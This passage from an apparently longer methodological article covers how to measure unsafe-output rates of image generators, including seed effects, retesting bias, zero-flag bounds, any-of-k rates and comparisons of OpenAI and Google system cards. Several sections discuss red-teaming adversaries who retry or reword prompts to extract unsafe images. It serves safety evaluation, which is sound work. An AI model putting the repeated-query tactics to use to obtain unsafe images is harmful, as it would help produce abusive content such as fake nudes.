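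For seven of the eight remaining models, the highest and lowest unsafe rates across generation seeds differed by 1.2 to 2.3 points. The eighth model's rate ranged from 13.5% to 19.9%. Testing one unfiltered and one filtered model with one seed each could have shown a benefit from filtering of 0.7 to 9.4 points.

This is more variation than 10,000 independent images should show. Given the paper's standard error of 0.4 points, four runs would typically span about 0.8 points. A generation seed may have affected many prompts in the same way, for instance because they all started from the same noise. Seed 314 gave the highest rate for seven of the eight models, whatever their training data, which supports this explanation. Adding prompts can't average out an error they all share, so a test with one image per prompt should use different seeds for different prompts.

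Even if the average had been steady, the verdicts for many individual prompts would have changed between runs. Under the beta fit for the 256-prompt run, two images for the same prompt get different verdicts about 13% of the time. Among 10,000 prompts with one image each, about 1,300 verdicts would change from one run to the next, roughly half in each direction. These changes mostly cancel, leaving a net difference of typically about 36 prompts, or less than half a percentage point.

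Measuring a single prompt's unsafe rate, p, takes far more images per prompt than measuring the average rate across prompts. If p is 50%, the standard error of the fraction of its images that are unsafe is 16 percentage points with ten images and still 5 points with 100.

### Retesting only the prompts that failed

If testers change the generator and rerun only the prompts they found unsafe, the second result will usually look better even if the change did nothing.

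Suppose every prompt has p = 10% and the tester makes one image for each of 1,000 prompts. About 100 prompts get flagged. If the tester reruns those 100 with new seeds, about ten get flagged again. All 1,000 prompts are still exactly as risky as before. The 100 were rerun only because chance produced a flagged image the first time, so the tester would be wrong to report that 90% of the failures are fixed.

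When p varies between prompts, those with a high p are more likely to be selected, so the false improvement is smaller. With the FLUX.1 Dev fit, the rate on the selected prompts would fall from 100% to the 63% calculated earlier, even though the generator hasn't changed.

Ten images per prompt reduce the problem but don't remove it. Under the same fit, 13% of affected prompts, or about 330 on I2P, would have no flag in a second set of ten images and would seem to have been repaired. About as many prompts that were clean the first time would now have a flag, but a tester who reran only the failures would miss them.

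Retesting only the prompts that passed a first test makes a generator look worse the second time. In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, the measured rate for prompts that had passed the one-seed test after ESD erasure rose from zero to 7% with new seeds.

Using the original seeds for the retest doesn't help. A change to the generator that merely disturbs the images, as a new seed would, can make some flagged images safe, but the retest leaves out the safe images that the same change made unsafe. The simplest remedy is to rerun the whole list of prompts. If that takes too much computing, the tester can use the first run only to choose prompts, then run both the old and the new generator on them with fresh seeds. That comparison is fair for the chosen prompts, but it won't show whether the change made other prompts riskier, as SAeUron probably did.

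### When no image gets a flag

A test with no flags is good news, but it doesn't show that p or m is zero. The largest p that would still give n clean images 5% of the time, if the images are independent, is

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Medical researchers call this the rule of three, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for drug trials with more than 30 participants and no observed harm. It gives an upper limit at 95% confidence. The numerator changes with the confidence level, a choice that *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* considers useful for small trials, and is about 4.6 for 99%.

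If 1,000 prompts with one image each produce no flags, m is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. Ten clean images for a single prompt are weak evidence, because under the exact formula p could still be as high as 26% at the same confidence level.

A test that finds no harmful outputs can still be strong evidence that they are not common. Kaur calculated that a language model with a true harm rate of 1% has a 0.5% chance of giving no harmful answers to 520 prompts. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance is 59%, and about 3,000 prompts are needed to bring it below 5%.

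The bound assumes independent trials, but ten images for the same prompt are not independent. A tester who generates ten images for each of 1,000 prompts and gets no flags therefore can't divide 3 by 10,000 and conclude that m is below 0.03%. If 0.2% of all prompts always gave an unsafe image, m would be almost seven times that limit, yet a sample of 1,000 prompts would include none of them 14% of the time, however many seeds the tester used.

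The safe way to calculate the limit is to count prompts rather than images. If none of 1,000 prompts produces an unsafe image, the any-of-10 rate is below 0.3%, and so is m, since it can't be higher than the any-of-10 rate. The limit of 0.03% would be right if the risk were spread evenly across prompts, but results that are all zeros can't show whether it is. Kaur suggests a model that allows for correlated answers, but for a test with no unsafe images, the correlation would have to be estimated from other data.

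The bound also applies only to prompts chosen the same way as the test prompts. Kaur compared two benchmarks of harmful text requests with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Without an assumption connecting the two kinds of prompt, a test that finds no harmful outputs on one kind doesn't bound the harm rate for the other.

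Finally, the bound applies to the rate of flagged images, which can be lower than the rate of unsafe images. Under the medical guidance, researchers should ask how thorough the methods for detecting harm were, and the same applies here. The weakest horror classifier in the previous section caught 16% of the horror images. If it flagged none of 1,000 images, each from a different prompt, the upper limit on the rate of images that really show horror would be 0.3% divided by 0.16, or about 1.9%.

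## Which rate answers which safety question?

An evaluator can use the per-image rate to estimate how many unsafe images a service produces, and an any-of-k rate to estimate how many requests show a user at least one unsafe image. The k should be larger if the user is deliberately trying again and again. A developer who wants to repair a defence needs the results for every prompt.

| Question | Rate | Prompts |
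|---|---|---|
| How many unsafe images does a service produce? | Per-image rate | Real requests, weighted by the number of images made from each |
| How often does a request show something unsafe? | Any-of-k, with k the number of images per request | Real requests, each counted once |
| Can a person who keeps trying get an unsafe image? | Any-of-k, with k the number of tries the person can afford, or the number of tries needed | Prompts that such a person would use |
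| Which prompts does a defence miss? | The flagged fraction for every prompt | The test list, with and without the defence |

### A service that returns four images

Suppose a service returns four images per request, and 10% of the images that reach users are unsafe. In 1,000 requests it makes 4,000 images, about 400 of them unsafe. The number of requests these 400 images affect depends on how unevenly the requests share the risk, as with the concentrated and even generators earlier:

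| Risk per image | Requests with an unsafe image | Unsafe images per affected request |
|---|---|---|
| 100% for a tenth of requests, zero for the rest | 100 | 4.0 |
| 50% for a fifth of requests, zero for the rest | 188 | 2.1 |
| 10% for every request | 344 | 1.2 |

If the service switched to one image per request, it would make about 100 unsafe images in all three cases. The number of affected requests would fall from 344 to 100 in the last case but stay at 100 in the first. Users who dislike their single image may ask again, which would undo some of the benefit.

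The any-of-4 rate also determines how many images an output filter would withhold if it rejected a whole request because of one unsafe image. In the first case, a perfect filter would withhold 400 images, all unsafe. In the last, it would withhold about 1,376 images, 976 of them harmless. Some services appear to work this way at least some of the time. *API Issue*, a user's post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes a request for six images that returned only an error from the output check, but the user also mentions other requests that returned fewer images than ordered.

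The figure of 344 assumes that the service draws the four images independently, which may not hold for products that plan several images together. heise online's *ChatGPT gets new image AI that thinks along and researches the web* reports that the thinking mode of ChatGPT Images 2.0 can make a series of up to eight images in one pass, with the same characters and objects throughout. If one image in a series is unsafe, the others probably have a higher risk too. A tester should therefore run complete requests, as a user would, and count those that produce at least one unsafe image.

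Without such a test, a per-image rate gives only a range. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for Images 2.0 reports that, in thinking mode, unsafe images that the filters missed made up 0.8% of the total. If every image in a series of eight carried that risk, between 0.8% and 6.7% of requests would show at least one unsafe image. The upper limit is eight times the per-image rate, so it doesn't require the images to be independent. Both limits apply to OpenAI's adversarial prompts, not to ordinary requests.

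A parent may care more about the risk over a whole year of use than the risk per request. If 0.1% of a child's requests produce something unsafe and the child makes 100 unrelated requests, the chance of at least one unsafe picture is 9.5%.

### Weighting by real use

A benchmark gives each prompt the same weight, but users make far more images from some prompts than from others. The share of a service's images that are unsafe is

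$$V=\sum_i w_i\,p_i$$

where $w_i$ is the share of all images that users make from prompt $i$. For the share of requests that return at least one unsafe image, the weights are shares of requests, written $v_i$:

$$\sum_i v_i\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

The two sets of weights differ if, for example, people ask for more pictures per request when they want something risky.

Small differences in V matter for the largest services. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that its users generate 4 billion images a week. At that volume, a difference of 0.01 percentage points in V corresponds to 400,000 images a week.

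A benchmark rate tells us little about V. Suppose a generator's per-image rate is 25% on a list of risky prompts, about what FLUX.1 Dev had on I2P. The next table shows V for different shares of risky prompts in real use, and for two possible rates on ordinary prompts:

| Share of images from risky prompts | V if ordinary prompts have p = 0.1% | V if ordinary prompts have p = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.12% | 1.02% |
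| 1% | 0.35% | 1.24% |
| 10% | 2.59% | 3.40% |

The benchmark rate is the same in all six cells, but V varies by a factor of 27. At 4 billion images a week, the number of unsafe images ranges from 5 million to 136 million. In the middle row of the last column, ordinary prompts produce four-fifths of the unsafe images, and a list of only risky prompts would miss that four-fifths.

The benchmark can also rank two generators in the wrong order for this purpose. Say generator A has a per-image rate of 15% on risky prompts and 0.5% on ordinary ones, while generator B has 25% and 0.1%. If 1% of images come from risky prompts, about 0.65% of A's images are unsafe, compared with 0.35% of B's.

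The any-of-k rate has the same problem. FLUX.1 Dev's any-of-10 rate of 54% on I2P doesn't mean half the users who make ten images will see an unsafe one. Reweighting the seven I2P categories to match real use would only partly help, because the sexual prompts in I2P may carry a very different risk from those a product's users type.

A developer can measure V directly by checking a random sample of its users' images. At a rate of 0.1%, a sample of 100,000 would contain about 100 unsafe images, which is enough to estimate V to within about a fifth of its value. People would have to review the flagged images, since most flags would be false alarms at such a low rate. Outside researchers rarely have access to such a sample, which is one reason they use benchmarks.

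### A person who keeps trying

For someone determined to get an unsafe image, k should be the number of tries that person can make. OpenAI says the faster of its two Images 2.6 models can make a low-quality image in as little as six seconds, so ten tries could take only a minute. A hosted service can limit the number of tries by charging for images, capping usage and suspending accounts. People who run a downloaded generator on their own computers are limited only by time and electricity.

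The k a person can reach in a given time therefore depends on how fast the generator is. FLUX SCFM needs four steps per image and its teacher, FLUX Dev, needs 50, so if each step takes equally long, the student can make 12 images in the time the teacher needs for one. On NSFW-56k, NudeNet flagged 25.6% of single FLUX Dev images, but it flagged at least one of just five student images for 63.9% of prompts. Ziv and Sharif used five images per prompt for both, which compares the models themselves fairly but leaves out the extra tries that speed allows.

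Another useful measure is the average number of images a prompt takes to produce its first unsafe one, which is 1/p, counting the unsafe image. With p = 10% the average is ten, although half of the people who try will succeed within seven. Over a list of prompts, a single prompt with p = 0 makes the average infinite because it never produces an unsafe image. Even without such prompts, the average is infinite under the beta model whenever a is 1 or less, because too many prompts have a tiny p. This applies to FLUX.1 Dev, whose fitted a was 0.245.

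A limit on the number of tries solves this. If the person stops after an unsafe image or after k tries, the expected number of tries is

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}(1-A_j),\qquad A_0=0$$

because the person makes try j + 1 only if the first j tries gave nothing unsafe. With the FLUX.1 Dev fit on I2P and a limit of ten, this comes to 6.1 tries per prompt. The person succeeds on 54% of the prompts, which works out at about 11 tries per success.

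Someone who wants an unsafe image from any prompt is much more likely to get one by changing the prompt each time. With a new random I2P prompt for every try, the chance of at least one unsafe image in ten tries is 94%, and it takes 1/m tries on average, or about four, to get the first one. The any-of-10 rate of 54% is the chance for someone who stays with one randomly chosen prompt.

The usual any-of-k test models an attacker imperfectly. Ziv and Sharif assume that the adversary controls the prompts, but their NudeNet@5 repeats each prompt unchanged and varies only the seed. A real attacker would also reword a prompt that failed. Ziv and Sharif separately test stronger adversaries, including some with access to the generator's weights, and such experiments show more about a skilled attacker than a larger k would.

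### Finding the prompts a defence misses

A developer repairing a defence needs to know which prompts still fail, and neither average shows that. The developer needs the fraction of each prompt's images that are flagged, with and without the defence. A prompt filter could block a prompt that fails ten times out of ten. Blocking one that fails once in ten would reject a request that is usually harmless, so checking the finished images makes more sense. These fractions would also show which I2P prompts became riskier with SAeUron, which can't be worked out from the published totals.

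As in the retests described earlier, many apparent changes are noise. A prompt with p = 30% both with and without the defence has about an 11% chance of giving at least three more flagged images in the second set of ten than in the first. The developer should therefore confirm the worst cases with fresh seeds before explaining them.

Some searches for failures don't need a rate. As Chouldechova and colleagues point out, red teaming often serves as an "existence proof", meaning that it aims to find examples of bad behaviour, including kinds that nobody had anticipated. For this purpose, it is enough to record the unsafe image with the prompt, seed and settings that produced it. The number of tries doesn't matter as long as nobody presents the result as a rate.

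### Should any-of-k be the headline figure?

Ziv and Sharif argue that their any-of-5 rates better reflect what a realistic adversary can do, because an adversary can keep querying the generator until it produces unsafe content. A generator with a low per-image rate may offer little protection against repeated queries.

When one image is enough to do harm, it is right to count a prompt once, however many of its images are unsafe. Someone who wants a fake nude picture of a classmate, for example, needs only one that looks convincing.

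The first of three main objections is that the definition doesn't fix k. Published tests have used 2, 5, 10 and 25, and a larger value always gives a rate at least as high. A developer can therefore pick a small k to make a product look safe, and the inventor of an attack can pick a large one to make the attack look strong. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to moving the goalposts.

The any-of-10 rate also saturates. If every prompt has a 30% chance of producing an unsafe image each time it is run on one generator and a 60% chance on another, their any-of-10 rates are 97.2% and 99.99%. The second generator produces unsafe images twice as often, but its any-of-10 rate is less than three points higher.

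Finally, the any-of-10 rate doesn't distinguish between a prompt that produces one unsafe image and a prompt that produces ten. Suppose all ten images for every prompt are unsafe without a defence, and exactly one per prompt is unsafe with it. The rate stays at 100% even though the defence has removed 90% of the unsafe images, which is a large improvement for anyone concerned with their volume.

Stating a scenario answers the objection about k by giving a reason for its value. For example, k = 4 suits a service that returns four images per request, and k = 20 suits one that limits users to 20 free images a day. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend defining a threat model, including the attacker's resources and constraints, before running the test. Readers who disagree with the scenario can then criticize the choice of k.

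The alternative is to report the whole curve from k = 1 up to the number of images per prompt. This deals with saturation too, because the two generators above are 30 points apart at k = 1 and 33 points apart at k = 2. The curve's value at k = 1 is the per-image rate, so it also shows the improvement when a defence reduces ten unsafe images to one. But a curve is harder to put in an abstract, and if two curves cross, someone still has to decide which k matters.

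Attack papers need one more comparison, because extra tries alone raise the rate. Chouldechova and colleagues want them to show that an attack given k tries beats sending the original prompt k times. For image generators, if the attack generates k images per prompt, that means running each original prompt with k different seeds.

On balance, the per-image rate is the better headline figure for a paper with no particular user in mind, because it doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of k. A paper about attackers can reasonably lead with an any-of-k rate if it explains why its k is realistic and reports the per-image rate alongside it.

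### What OpenAI and Google publish

Developers describe the safety tests of their products in documents called system cards or model cards. Recent cards from OpenAI and Google differ greatly in how much they disclose about image generation:

| Card | What it counts | Images per prompt | Blocked requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Images 2.0, standard mode (April 2026) | Unsafe images before filtering, and those the filters missed | One on average | Count as safe outputs |
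| ChatGPT Images 2.0, thinking mode (April 2026) | The same | About 2.2 on average | Count as safe outputs |
| ChatGPT Images 2.5 (September 2026) | Prompts that end in a safe image, a block or an unsafe image | Not stated | A separate outcome, included in the total |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image (June 2026) | No unsafe rate | Not stated | Not stated |

None of the four rows contains an any-of-k rate for k above 1, although OpenAI must have several images for at least some thinking-mode prompts.

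For Images 2.5, 1.09% of adversarial prompts would have ended in an unsafe image reaching the user with the Sunburst model and 1.41% with Flare, compared with 1.64% for the older Images 2.0. OpenAI compared the models with McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts on which two models had different outcomes. The test requires a single outcome for each prompt and model, so each prompt probably counted once. The percentages are consistent with 34, 44 and 51 unsafe outcomes among 3,112 prompts, the same number of prompts as in April.

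None of the differences in unsafe outcomes was statistically significant. Some differences between categories look large only because the counts are small. For sexual prompts, the rates of 0.52%, 1.04% and 2.07% would be consistent with one, two and four unsafe outcomes among 193 prompts. The apparent fourfold improvement from Images 2.0 to Sunburst may therefore reflect a difference of three prompts.

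The two OpenAI cards also give different results for the same product. The share of unsafe images that got past the filters was 0.9% for the standard mode of Images 2.0 in the April card and 1.64% for Images 2.0 in the September card. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. The September card doesn't specify the mode, and the prompts, grader or filters may also have changed. Comparing the April figure for Images 2.0 with the September figure for Sunburst would make the newer model look slightly worse, although it did slightly better than Images 2.0 in the September test.

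If each of these outcomes came from a single image, a user who sent Images 2.0 the same kind of adversarial prompt and asked for four independent images would have a 1.64% to 6.4% chance of seeing at least one unsafe image. Nothing in the card narrows this range.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026) gives detailed figures for image quality but none for safety. It compares the model's quality with that of eight other generators, using human preference ratings with margins of error. For safety, it lists the types of evaluation used, such as automated tests during training, specialist red teaming and reviews by people outside the development team. It also names the policies the model should follow and refers readers to the underlying text model's card for more detail.

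A text model's safety results can't substitute for an image generator's. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image*, the card for an image generator based on Gemini 3 Flash, describes its safety evaluations in general terms. The *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* reports safety results as changes from Gemini 2.5 Flash, with −3.1% for text answers to text and −2.3% for text answers to images. Neither result covers generated pictures, and neither gives the rate itself. A drop of 2.3 percentage points could mean a fall from 3% to 0.7% or from 30% to 27.7%.

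Both companies have since published cards for newer image generators. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists one for ChatGPT Images 2.6, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists one for Nano Banana 2.1, dated 6 October 2026.
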